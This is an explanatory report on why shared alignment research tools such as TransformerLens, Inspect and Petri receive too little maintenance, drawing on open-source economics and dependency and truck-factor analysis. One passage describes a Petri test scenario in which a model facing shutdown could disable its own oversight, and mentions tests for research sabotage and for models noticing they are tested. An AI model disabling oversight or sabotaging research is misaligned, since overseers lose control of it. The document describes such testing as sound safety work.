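# What open-source sustainability research says about maintaining alignment research tools

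## Shared alignment tools and the open-source research that bears on them

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Much of the daily work depends on shared software and data, which together make up alignment research infrastructure: libraries for looking inside a model, frameworks for testing one, ready-made tests, and the questions or scenarios used in those tests. Most of this infrastructure is open-source software, which Brookings' *Strengthening digital infrastructure* defines as software with public source code that anyone can freely use and modify. Many people use these tools, but few maintain them. Researchers have studied this imbalance in open-source software generally since at least the early 2000s, and their findings are useful to alignment researchers to the extent that alignment tools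 resemble other open-source software.

### One change, from complaint to release

TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, shows how such a project runs. Its maintainers ask users to search its public list of issues and raise a new one only if they find no answer. Suppose a researcher loads one of Meta's Llama models and notices that the library's outputs differ from those of the original. If the list has no answer, she reports the error there. The library did have a fault roughly like this in its handling of RoPE, the calculation Llama models use to encode word order.

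A programmer with the username mntss wrote a correction and so became a contributor. A contributor is anyone who submits a change to a project, whether or not they look after it afterwards. Contributors normally work in a copy of the code and then open a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer must review before it becomes part of the project. Maintainers have the right and the duty to review changes, fix faults and release new versions. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists the correction as pull request 910 in version 2.15.1, which users got when they next updated.

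TransformerLens also needs other software to run (its dependencies), including PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. A few versions before the RoPE fix, a maintainer had to remove an upper limit on the PyTorch versions that TransformerLens would accept. Changes in other people's software create this kind of work even when no user has complained.

If nobody had answered the pull request, mntss could have kept the corrected copy and developed it separately, as a fork. On GitHub, the website where most of this work happens, a fork is usually a temporary copy that the contributor merges back, as Nadia Eghbal explains in *Roads and Bridges* (2016), a report for the Ford Foundation. The older sense of "fork", a lasting split, is the one that matters for a project's survival. Sharma, Bock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, the record of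 a workshop of 24 scholars and practitioners, that such splits can fragment a community, though they add that projects which split over business models have often reunited years later. The right to fork protects users if a maintainer stops answering, but they still need someone to maintain the fork.

### What alignment researchers share

TransformerLens is a library for interpretability research, which tries to work out what algorithms a model has learned. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The library stores these and lets a researcher edit, remove or replace them while the model runs. If replacing an activation changes the model's answer, the part of the model that produced it probably contributes to that answer. Neel Nanda wrote the library after he left the interpretability team at Anthropic, an AI company, and found few open tools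 for examining models' internals, although there were many for running and training models. It now supports more than 9,000 models. Researchers have used it in published work on how small models learn to generalise and on finding circuits automatically, and the ARENA course uses it to teach newcomers.

Inspect is a framework for writing and running tests of AI models, created by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. OECD's *Inspect* describes its purpose as letting testers, from start-ups to governments, assess particular capabilities of a model and produce a score. It supplies the parts that every test needs, such as prompts, tools for the model to use and grading by a second model. UK AISI counts more than 240 contributors. It also reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial because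 Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the organisation's worries about the effort of switching and the loss of control over major decisions, and says Apollo came to trust the Inspect team to maintain the software for at least a few years. Any group that adopts a shared tool similarly relies on others to maintain it.

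The Inspect framework has almost no evaluations of its own, so Inspect Evals provides a collection written for it, covering coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, safeguards and other fields. JJ Allaire of AISI wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had previously implemented the same benchmarks separately and privately, which duplicated work and prevented peer review. The other option was unmaintained research code from individual papers, according to Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit that used to run the collection. Arcadia Impact counted over 90 evaluations in it by September 2025. Another nonprofit, Generality Labs, now maintains the collection. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), it accepts pull requests only from contributors it has already approved.

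Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates auditing, the search for bad behaviour that nobody has yet written a fixed test for. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the process. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" in ordinary language, and an auditor model plays out the scenario, inventing the tools and documents it needs. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to try another approach. In one example, it poses as a hospital administrator whose files reveal that management will shut down AI systems that favour expensive treatments, and the model under test has access to a file it could use to switch off its own oversight. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, and the researcher reads the transcripts that look worst. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test whether a model tends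 to sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, has since taken over its development.

The last kind of infrastructure is data. Anthropic published 111 seed instructions with Petri, and these scenarios work as a small safety dataset that different groups can run on different models to compare results. Anthropic ran all of them on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. It called the instructions rough starting points, not a polished evaluation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make models less likely to notice that they are being tested, so the data needed further work within four months.

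These examples depend on one another. Inspect Evals and Petri both run on Inspect, and the seed instructions were written for Petri's auditor. UK AISI lists further extensions to Inspect from Hugging Face, Groq, Transluce and others. A fault in Inspect, or a lapse in its maintenance, could therefore affect results at organisations that never chose it directly.

### Building and maintaining

Building a tool ends with a release. Maintaining it starts there and goes on for as long as anyone uses it.

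The recent history of TransformerLens shows how much of the labour goes into maintenance. In its first two major versions, programmers had to rewrite every new kind of model to fit the library's single internal design. Jonah Larson, in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026), calls this the worst problem of those versions, because support for new models fell behind the field and requests for particular models piled up in the list of issues. The code still worked as it always had, but the models people wanted to study had changed. Version 3.0, which took more than a year of work, leaves each model in its original form and wraps it in a thin adapter. It supports 48 model architectures, compared with roughly two dozen families at the time of version 2.0. This large development project was meant to make maintenance easier, but it also added a compatibility layer that keeps the old names for parts of a model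 working, which Larson notes takes effort to maintain.

In practice maintenance of a shared tool includes at least the following:

- Reviewing pull requests. In the volunteer programme that *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes for Inspect Evals, a manager and a fellow contributor review the plan for a new evaluation, and then review the draft code as well.
- Fixing bugs, and releasing the fixes. Speed depends on who is free. When somebody found a serious security flaw in RubyGems, a service that distributes code, in 2013, the repair had to wait for the weekend because every maintainer had a full-time job elsewhere, as recounted in Ford Foundation's *Every day we rely on digital infrastructure built by volunteers*.
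- Keeping the tool compatible with new models and with changing dependencies. One test in Inspect Evals does not run on the two latest versions of Python that the project supports, because the collection installs a package that the test needs only on older ones.
- Documentation, including guides for users who must move from one version to the next.
- Support: answering questions, sorting reports of faults, and telling people which of their requests the project will not take on.

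*Taking roads and bridges literally* (2026), an essay on how governments might pay for this work, adds test coverage, performance measurements and security review to the list above. It proposes paying for all of it through fixed-term contracts, because the software around a library changes faster than concrete weathers. A one-off grant is better suited to building software than to any of these tasks.

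Even the longer list is incomplete. Sharma and colleagues distinguish maintaining the product from maintaining the community, and consider both equally necessary. Maintaining the community includes finding the next maintainer, which TransformerLens has done through personal acquaintance. Bryce Meyer recalls in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he took over part-time after a chat with Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher. Meyer sought small grants to pay for his hours. He later introduced the project to Larson, whom he knew from earlier work, and Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026. Both handovers succeeded, but neither followed a procedure that would have worked without a suitable acquaintance.

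### "Roads and Bridges" and the research around it

Eghbal's report popularized the general problem by comparing open-source code to physical infrastructure. Anyone may drive over a bridge, and everyone understands that somebody must pay to maintain it. In the United States, more than half of government spending on transport and water infrastructure goes to maintenance. Open-source code is also a public good, since it is hard to stop anyone from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others, but it has no comparable budget.

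Her main case is OpenSSL, a free encryption library that two-thirds of web servers relied on by 2014. One developer worked on it full time, and the foundation that handled its money never received more than $2,000 a year in donations. That April, engineers at two companies found Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the code since 2011 and could expose passwords and credit card details. The first wave of donations afterwards came to about $9,000. Larger funding then paid for four full-time staff for three years. Halfway through that period, Steve Marquess, who ran the business side, did not know what would happen when it ended.

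The case shows that very wide use does not by itself bring in money. It is weaker evidence that a lack of money caused the flaw, since well-funded software has serious flaws too. Eghbal argues more broadly that the users of open source have changed. GitHub made it easy to publish a project and to send requests to one, so many projects now have one or two maintainers and a growing number of users who do not see themselves as part of a community. This seems likely to happen to an interpretability library that doubles as teaching material.

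*Taking roads and bridges literally* argues that the comparison between software and physical infrastructure stopped too soon. American law requires inspections of every public-road bridge over twenty feet long, by default every 24 months, and fuel taxes provide recurring money for repairs. Calling software "infrastructure" has led mostly to voluntary sponsorship, with no comparable inspection requirement or recurring funding. The objection is fair and also applies to alignment tools, because describing a library as critical does not fund the review of its pull requests.

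Curto-Millet and Corsín Jiménez (2022), in *The sustainability of open source commons*, reviewed papers from leading journals and found that many borrow their idea of sustainability from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied commons, which are resources that a group shares and looks after under its own rules. For Ostrom, a commons lasts as long as people take out no more than is replaced. That idea suits finite natural resources but fits code badly, since downloading a library leaves just as much for the next user, though its users can exhaust its maintainers' time.

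The evidence comes from several methods with different weaknesses. Researchers can use surveys to ask people why they contribute or what they need, which no archive records. Larson has announced a survey of TransformerLens users. But the hardest people to reach are those who gave up on using or maintaining a tool, and they are often the ones researchers would most like to hear from.

Repository mining, the statistical analysis of a project's public record of changes, avoids that problem and can cover thousands of projects at once, but it misses work that leaves little trace. Sharma and colleagues point out that measures of code contributions ignore reviewing, so such a measure would credit mntss for the RoPE fix but not the reviewer. They also caution that small projects produce too little data for these measures, which limits their use here because many alignment tools are small.

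Case histories like that of OpenSSL can show how one event led to another, but they are weak evidence of how common those events are. Writers also tend to pick disasters and famous rescues over projects that quietly stopped.

In 2002 the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that skilled programmers give their work to a public good because they enjoy it and gain from it in the long run. Curto-Millet and Corsín Jiménez complain that this explanation encouraged others to treat the supply of volunteers as assured, although projects often fail. The motives that lead someone to contribute a feature may not lead them to answer bug reports about it five years later.

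People who run or fund alignment tools need to learn from this research why shared software that so many rely on receives so little money and work, and which arrangements have kept comparable software maintained.

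## Why shared research software gets too little money and work

The upkeep of a shared tool can be worth far more to its users than it costs, even though no single user has reason to pay for it. Economists explain this with the theory of public goods. A laboratory buys computing time until another hour would be worth no more to it than the hour costs. But a fix to a shared library benefits every laboratory that installs the next version. Maintenance is therefore at its efficient level when the marginal benefit (the value of one more hour of a maintainer's time), added up across all users, equals the marginal cost of that hour. Economists call this the Samuelson condition, after Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1954.

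### Ten laboratories and one maintainer

Suppose ten laboratories use the same interpretability library. A full-time maintainer would cost $150,000 a year and save each laboratory $40,000 a year in staff time, or $400,000 in total, so the post is worth funding. But a laboratory that funded the post by itself would spend $150,000 to save $40,000. If each laboratory considers only its own costs and savings, none will hire a maintainer.

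The condition determines how much work to buy as well as whether to buy any. Suppose the most urgent quarter of the maintainer's hours is worth $20,000 to each laboratory, and the following quarters are worth $11,000, $6,000 and $3,000. Each quarter costs $37,500, and the ten laboratories together value them at $200,000, $110,000, $60,000 and $30,000. They should buy the first three quarters but not the last, which costs more than it is worth to them. If each laboratory decides separately, they buy none, because even the first quarter costs more than it is worth to a single laboratory.

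An equal split of the full salary would cost each laboratory $15,000 and leave it $25,000 better off. Each would do better still if the other nine paid, which is the free-rider problem. Four laboratories could share the salary and still benefit, but they would gain only $2,500 each, while the other six would gain $40,000 each without paying. Each of the four therefore has a reason not to contribute. A laboratory that stood to gain $200,000 would solve the problem by paying the whole salary itself, but it would probably choose the maintainer's tasks to suit its own needs. Inspect and Petri both came from organisations that needed them for their own testing.

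The example leaves out some people who benefit. If an auditing tool exposes a dangerous fault in a model, people who have never heard of the tool gain too, and the sum should include their gains. This is a reason for grant-makers to pay, though few of them fund alignment work. Free riding is also not inevitable. Ostrom studied groups that agreed on contributions and enforced them. Quadratic funding, which matches small donations, is meant to bring voluntary giving closer to the efficient amount.

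### When any one user could do the job

Many maintenance tasks take much less work than a salaried job. Correcting an error in how a library loads one model may take an afternoon and save every user several days. Any user would gain by correcting it, but would gain more if somebody else did. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game.

In the game, n users decide at the same moment whether to act. If at least one acts, everyone receives a benefit b. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Each user who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. The game has solutions in which exactly one user acts and the rest rely on her, but strangers have no way to agree on who that is. The usual prediction is therefore the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every user acts with the same probability.

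In that equilibrium acting and waiting must be equally good, or everyone would switch to the better choice. Acting brings b − c for certain. Waiting brings b unless all of the other n − 1 users wait too. If q is the chance that any one user waits, then:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody acts is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). When the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

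| Users | Chance that a given user acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 58% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 51% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% | 48% |

The risk that nobody acts grows with the number of users, but never exceeds c/b, which is 20% here. Work is also wasted when two or more users do the same job, which happens about half the time with ten users (last column). For example, before Inspect Evals, organisations implemented the same benchmarks separately.

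The prediction about group size has done badly in experiments. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people play the game once for money, in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100. The benefit was €10 and the cost €5 or €8. About a fifth of the players in the groups of about 100 volunteered, although the equilibrium rate for that size is below 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but only 67% of the groups of three did when the cost was €5, and 41% when it was €8. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the evidence for large groups is limited. But Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found that larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often.

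Software breaks several of the game's assumptions, and not always in a helpful direction:

- Users do not decide blindly at the same moment. On GitHub they can see whether somebody has already opened a pull request. This prevents some duplication but also lets everyone wait. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to invest. About 84% of the groups succeeded, and in some two-thirds of those cases the investment came at the very last moments.
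- Costs are unequal. A maintainer may fix in an hour what would take a newcomer a week, so the job falls to the same person each time. That works until the person leaves.
- One volunteer is often not enough. A correction also needs a maintainer's review, and far fewer people can review a patch than can write one.
- The game ends after one decision and maintenance does not, so a player's readiness to give up €5 once is weak evidence about it.

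The game also treats volunteering as nothing but a cost. That assumption fails too, and its failure explains much of why open-source software exists.

### Why people write it anyway

The economist Mancur Olson concluded in 1965 that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing the best amount of a collective good. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) contrast this with the Linux operating system, reporting that more than 12,000 programmers had contributed unpaid work to it. The researchers suspected that some people would rather do a good deed themselves than leave it to someone else. In their experiment, all but one member of each group received $10, and any of them could give up $1 or $4 to help the person who had received nothing. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible moment, even though others could have done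 it.

The share depended on how much helping cost and whether donors were recognized. When helping cost $1, it was 22% if donors stayed anonymous and 36% if the experimenters named them to the room. When helping cost $4, the figures were 15% and 19%. The estimates are imprecise, but recognition seems to have had less effect when helping cost more, and maintaining software for years is a much larger sacrifice than $4. Bergstrom and colleagues add that such people are enough to overcome free riding unless the task needs wide participation.

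In *The Inverse Commons*, Eric Raymond, an early advocate of open source, argued instead that users make software more valuable when they add their own fixes, so "the grass grows taller when it's grazed upon." That holds only while somebody reviews the fixes, and Raymond conceded that the lack of overuse does not explain why anyone supplies the software in the first place.

Lerner and Tirole (2000) argue in *The Simple Economics of Open Source* that programmers contribute when the immediate and delayed benefits together are worth more to them than their time. The immediate benefit is often a program that solves the programmer's own problem. The founders of the three projects studied in the paper, the Apache web server, the programming language Perl and the mail program Sendmail, all started from a difficulty in their daily work. The delayed benefit is reputation, which brings job offers,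 access to investors and the respect of other programmers.

*Open Source Software* (Johnson, 2002) uses a model to show that wanting to use a piece of software is not always enough motive to develop it. Each user who can program decides whether to develop an improvement that everyone else can then use for free. In the earlier version that Lerner and Tirole summarise, each person knows only their own cost of doing the work and their own value from using the result. A larger group of potential developers is more likely to include someone who values the improvement highly, but it also gives each of them more reason to wait for someone else to do the work. Adding developers therefore doesn't necessarily make the improvement more likely to appear. Johnson suggests that this kind of reasoning may explain why some useful programs never get written.

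Lerner and Tirole doubted that enjoyment explained much about why people contribute to open source, since programmers on a commercial team can enjoy the same challenges and company. Contributors themselves put more weight on it. *Open source maintainers* (Ramaswami, 2023) summarises two surveys in which respondents consistently ranked learning, creative work and making an impact above getting paid, though people may prefer to report more flattering motives. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents had full-time jobs, and slightly over half received some pay for their open-source work.

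### Credit for papers and for upkeep

These motives favour some kinds of work over others. Drawing on economic theory, Lerner and Tirole argue that work is a good way to build a reputation when the right audience can see it, effort makes a large difference to the result, and the result is informative about talent. They expected operating systems and programming languages to meet these conditions, because other programmers are the audience. They expected documentation, easy interfaces, technical support and backward compatibility (keeping existing users' code working after a change) to meet them less well, and much of this work is maintenance.

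Academic research probably makes the difference larger. A paper that introduces a benchmark carries its authors' names, and a hiring committee can read it and count its citations. Someone who updates the benchmark two years later to run on a new version of Python may be named in the release notes, but few committees read those. A committee would also learn little about her talent from a routine update, since many competent programmers could have made it, and users notice nothing if she does the job well. Researchers also maintain code because they use it themselves, but that motive does not last long. A doctoral student needs the code to work until the thesis is finished, and other people may need it for years after that.

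This is an inference from a theory of incentives, and the evidence for that theory is modest. Lerner and Tirole studied three successful projects through documents and interviews. The surveys support the theory for at least one task. According to Ramaswami, respondents spent very little time on security issues and expressed little interest in them. Projects can also choose to give credit more widely. Apache named every contributor on its website, including people who had only reported a problem, and many of its skilled programmers went on to jobs at IBM and other companies. Even so, workshop participants quoted by Sharma and colleagues treated open-source maintenance as a career that is not yet possible.

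Reputation can also draw in too much work. *Incentives for the Over-Provision of Public Goods* (Sacks, 2021) models public goods whose contributors gain private benefits such as status. In the model, these benefits reduce free riding but can lead to over-provision. A research field could therefore have more new benchmarks than it can use and too few that still run. A grant for a new feature may also pay for something a researcher would have built for a paper anyway. Ramaswami recommends spending money on mundane but important work, such as security audits and documentation, so that contributors are free to do the parts they prefer.

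### What open-source software is worth

Appeals for funding often cite an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou published it in *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School working paper sponsored by the Linux Foundation. Whitacre (2024) describes their method in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*. They first estimated that rewriting the most widely used packages would cost $4.15 billion, using COCOMO II, a standard model that converts a program's size into programmers' time. They then multiplied each package's cost by an estimate of how many companies used it, which gave $8.8 trillion. This is what companies would have had to spend if open source had never existed and each had to write its own copy of everything. It is about 2,100 times the first figure because it counts the same code again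 for each company.

Whitacre, who then worked for the software company Sentry, objects that if a free package disappeared, companies would not each rewrite it. Some firm would write a replacement and sell it to the rest. The working paper covers that case in an appendix and estimates the value at $177 million, roughly 50,000 times less than its headline figure of $8.8 trillion. His objection to the headline figure is sound, since nobody would write the same encryption library thousands of times. But $177 million is also a poor measure of value. A buyer who pays $100 for a program may have been willing to pay $10,000, so prices show only the minimum that the software is worth to its users.

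Villa (2024) allows that the larger figure may be too optimistic but thinks it is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out operating systems and apparently web browsers. Villa makes this argument in *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars*, a post for Tidelift, a company with a commercial interest in open-source support. The estimates also depend heavily on their assumptions, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*. Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and elsewhere had already warned in *Measuring the Cost of Open Source Software Innovation on GitHub* (2022) that no standard method could satisfactorily measure the scope and impact of open source.

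These figures all estimate what the existing code is worth, but the Samuelson condition concerns what another year of maintenance would add, which is what a funder needs to know. A very valuable library can need almost no further work, while another can have only a few dozen users who will all lose months if nobody adapts it to the next generation of models.

The working paper found that 5% of developers, nearly 3,000 people, produced 96% of the value, according to The Decoder's *Study*, a news report on the paper. Ramaswami cites a separate count of 50 leading packages, in which just 136 people had written over four-fifths of the added code. We would expect this concentration if contributing were much harder for some people than for others. Losing a handful of these developers could matter a great deal, but the concentration does not prove that too little work gets done, since a few experts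 may be able to do it most efficiently.

### Are alignment tools short of maintenance?

The arguments so far give reason to expect that shared tools will get too little upkeep. But a neglected alignment tool isn't necessarily an example of this. Laboratories may prefer to keep private copies, or the tool may have had little value, and these cases are hard to tell apart from outside.

Private copies are common elsewhere. Wladawsky-Berger reports a late 2025 Linux Foundation survey with 567 usable responses, in which 45% of respondents maintained private forks. The most common reasons were a need for custom features (54%), integration with internal systems (44%) and security or compliance (37%). All three could apply to a company that tests unreleased models. The average organisation kept 86 forks and spent about 60 hours on each per release cycle, but organisations with fewer than 250 staff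 spent only 147 hours in total. For a small laboratory, that may be less trouble than persuading an outside project to accept its changes.

The same respondents estimated that the benefits of contributing to open source were 2.5 times the cost. That figure is self-reported, and the Linux Foundation exists to promote shared projects. If the ratio held for alignment laboratories, self-interest would already lead them to fund a good deal of maintenance.

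Whether a shared version is worth maintaining can depend on how many laboratories want it. In the invented case, if six of the ten prefer their own copies, the other four together still gain $160,000 from a maintainer who costs $150,000. If a seventh leaves, the remaining three together gain only $120,000, which is less than the maintainer costs, so they are right to stop maintaining the tool.

A funder could help to tell these cases apart by asking laboratories to list the changes in their private copies, without asking for the code. If several laboratories have each repaired the same incompatibility, a shared maintainer would have saved them money, but if each copy holds features that only its owner needs, little work has been wasted. Apollo Research's move from its own framework to Inspect suggests that at least some organisations keep private tools only until a good shared one exists,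 though few tools have a government institute behind them, as Inspect does.

Low use after a tool has lapsed proves little about its value, because people leave software that has stopped working. The useful evidence comes from before the lapse. If use was steady until the tool broke, and its users then kept using old versions or wrote substitutes, they probably valued it. If they gradually left while it still worked well, or moved to something better, lack of money was not the problem. Requests in a public issue list are weaker evidence, because posting one takes almost no effort. Those that accumulated for TransformerLens before version 3.0 do show that people wanted more models supported.

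A laboratory's refusal to pay for a shared tool is hard to interpret, because it may not care about the tool or may value it and hope others will pay. A conditional pledge is more informative. Suppose a funder asks the ten laboratories to promise $15,000 each, with the promises binding only if all ten sign. A laboratory that expects to gain $40,000 can no longer leave the bill to the others, because its own refusal would end the plan. If several laboratories that could afford the pledge still decline, the maintainer is probably worth less to them than the funder supposed.

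## Finding out which tools matter and whether they are healthy

A conditional pledge tests the demand for one tool. A funder with twenty candidates first needs a quicker way to sort them, and so does a maintainer who wants to know which projects her library relies on. The four steps are to list the dependencies between projects, rank the projects by what would stop if each failed, count the maintainers of the important ones, and then check the condition of those projects. Ranking early saves time because a proper check takes hours and many packages on a full list are easy to replace.

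### Listing dependencies

A Python package's metadata lists its direct dependencies. Their dependencies are the package's indirect dependencies. The simplest way to find them all is to install the tool in an empty environment and list everything that came with it. For Petri, the list would include Inspect and everything Inspect needs.

The list will have gaps. An evaluation may download its questions from a website, send answers to a company's model for grading, or contain code copied from another project. Package metadata may show none of this, so somebody has to read the code. The grading model is easy to overlook, but if the company withdraws it, scores from a replacement may not be comparable with older ones.

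A funder also needs to know who uses a given tool. Package registries record which published packages depend on a library, but much research code is in a repository that accompanies a paper and never becomes a package. Searching public code for lines that import the library will find more of these users, such as researchers whose papers rely on TransformerLens. A funder will only learn about private use inside companies if someone asks.

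Repository indexes are a useful but rough starting point. In mid-2025, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics* listed 64 repositories under the label "mechanistic-interpretability", with the date of each one's last change. The list included pyvene, a Stanford library with 758 stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), but also a personal website and data on a tuberculosis enzyme, and it omitted TransformerLens. Repository owners choose their own labels, so such lists can miss relevant tools and include unrelated repositories.

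### Ranking them by what would stop

A team can judge how much each item on the list matters by asking what would stop if it failed, how soon, and how long a replacement would take. For example, an evaluation team might depend on Inspect, a plotting library and a small package that reads one unusual file format. If Inspect broke, every test would stop that day. If the plotting library broke, the team would draw its charts with something else. If the small package broke, only one test would stop, which would be serious only if a decision to release a model were waiting for that test.

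Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, applied a formula for this kind of ranking to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the registry from which most Python users install software. Their snapshot from February 2026 holds 718,750 packages and about 2.07 million dependencies. Each package has a maintenance score from 0 to 10, which reflects its recent activity. The impact of a change in maintenance is then:

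impact = change in the package's score × number of packages that need it, directly or indirectly (including itself)

The researchers simulated an improvement, which raises a package's score to 10, and a decline, which lowers it to 0. For a package that scores 2 and that 1,000 packages need, improvement would add 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 points and decline would subtract 2,000. For a package that already scores 10 and that 5,000 packages need, improvement would add nothing and decline would subtract 50,000 points. The two scenarios therefore produce different rankings. The researchers took the top packages from each ranking that together made up 80% of the total impact, then merged the two lists.

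The merged list has 730 packages, or 0.1% of the registry. The researchers compared it with the top 730 packages by PageRank, which ranks a package highly if other highly ranked packages depend on it, and with the packages that three existing programmes support. Tidelift pays maintainers from companies' subscriptions, Ecosyste.ms runs a fund for widely reused projects, and GitHub Sponsors lets anyone donate to a developer.

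| Selection | Packages | Share of simulated improvement | Share of simulated decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest impact | 730 | 80% | 82% |
| Highest PageRank | 730 | 70% | 85% |
| Tidelift | 277 | 23% | 39% |
| Ecosyste.ms fund | 97 | 26% | 38% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 28% | 37% |

The top row was bound to do well, since the researchers chose those packages with the same formula they used to score them, and 80% was their target. The finding is how few packages it takes to reach that target. The existing programmes support different numbers of packages, so their shares are not directly comparable. PageRank is slightly better at finding the packages whose decline would do most harm, so it is a reasonable choice for someone worried mainly about failures.

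The scores and the impacts are simulated, and nobody has tested whether money would raise a score from 2 to 10. The model also gives a low activity score to a library that is finished and needs no changes, which makes it look like one of the best places to spend money if many packages need it.

For alignment tools, the model is most useful for finding neglected packages that Inspect or TransformerLens depends on. It would probably rank the tools themselves near the bottom, because few published packages depend on them. It gives no more weight to an evaluation that informs the release of a dangerous AI model than to a hobby project. A funder could keep the multiplication but replace the number of dependent packages with, for example, the number of research groups or evaluations that would stop without the tool.

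### Counting the people who know the code

Among the 730 packages, Tsakpinis and colleagues counted 311 (43%) with a single maintainer. The scale of the study forced them to use a crude method. They counted one maintainer for a personal repository and, for an organisation's repository, as many maintainers as the organisation had listed members, even though only one member of a forty-person organisation may work on the code. Tom's Hardware's *Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on just one or two* describes a hand-picked list of 23 critical projects, of which 11 had one or two maintainers.

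The truck factor replaces membership lists with evidence of who wrote what. It is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a project's files without anyone who knows them. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, published the algorithm that later studies have mostly used. It starts by discarding documentation and code copied from other projects, and by merging accounts that belong to the same person. Then it gives each developer an authorship score for each file:

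score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not. DL is the number of changes she has made to it, and AC is the number that everyone else has made. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. Creating a file counts about as much as seven later changes. Other people's changes lower the score, but each one lowers it less than the one before. The first ten take off 0.77 and the next ten take off 0.21.

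The algorithm divides each score by the highest score for the same file. A developer counts as an author of a file if the result is above 0.75 and her original score is at least 3.293. A file can have several authors. Avelino and colleagues chose these thresholds after checking 120 files from six projects by hand.

Suppose an interpretability library has ten files and three developers. Ana created the file that loads models and has changed it five times since. Ben has changed it 12 times and Chloe once.

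| Developer | Created it | Own changes | Others' changes | Score | Share of top score | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 5 | 13 | 4.36 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Ben | No | 12 | 6 | 4.64 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Chloe | No | 1 | 17 | 2.53 | 0.55 | No |

Suppose that, by the same calculation, Ana is the only author of four of the ten files, Ana and Ben are joint authors of two, Ben is the only author of two and Chloe is the only author of two. The algorithm removes whoever has the most files, and repeats this until more than half the files have no author. It first removes Ana, who has six files, leaving four without an author. It then removes Ben, who has four, leaving eight without an author. The algorithm stops after these two removals, so the truck factor is 2.

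Small differences in how often someone changed a file can change the result. If Ben had changed the loading file twice instead of 12 times, he would score 3.00, below the minimum to count as an author. If he also didn't count as an author of the other shared file, Ana's departure alone would leave six files without an author, and the truck factor would be 1.

Avelino and colleagues ran the algorithm on 133 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor was 1 for 45 of them and 2 for another 42, so about two-thirds depended on one or two people. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. The researchers asked the developers whether the results were right, and analysed answers from 62 projects. Where the answer was clear, developers from 84% of the projects agreed at least partly that the algorithm had named the main authors. Only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project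 in trouble. Most of those who disagreed said somebody else could take over. The truck factor is therefore better at identifying key people than at predicting what happens when they leave.

The formula's most serious fault for this purpose is that it ignores dates. If Ana left two years ago, she still counts as an author of six files. The library's calculated truck factor is then 2, even though losing Ben alone would stall the project. Six developers in the survey rejected the results because other people had since taken over their projects. Anyone using the truck factor should exclude people who have left and recalculate it.

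It also treats all files alike. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included thousands of installation recipes from outside contributors, and 2 when they left the recipes out. Inspect Evals has a similar structure, with many separately written evaluations around some shared code, so a single truck factor for the whole collection would probably make it look much safer than it is. It would be better to calculate one for the shared code and check separately whether anyone still understands each important evaluation.

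Authorship is an imperfect sign that someone knows the code. A developer of the programming language Clojure told the researchers that after long enough, even a file's author must approach it "with essentially fresh eyes". Coding assistants make the problem worse, because the person who submits generated code may never have understood it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) studies how this affects the truck factor. The algorithm also uses only the code's history, so it cannot show who holds the passwords. A project with three authors may have only one person who can publish a release.

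### What happens when they leave

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied the histories of 1,932 popular GitHub projects. They counted a project as abandoned when all its truck-factor developers had left, and a developer as having left if her last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. 315 projects (16%) were abandoned at least once. Of these, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning someone new did enough work to become a truck-factor developer.

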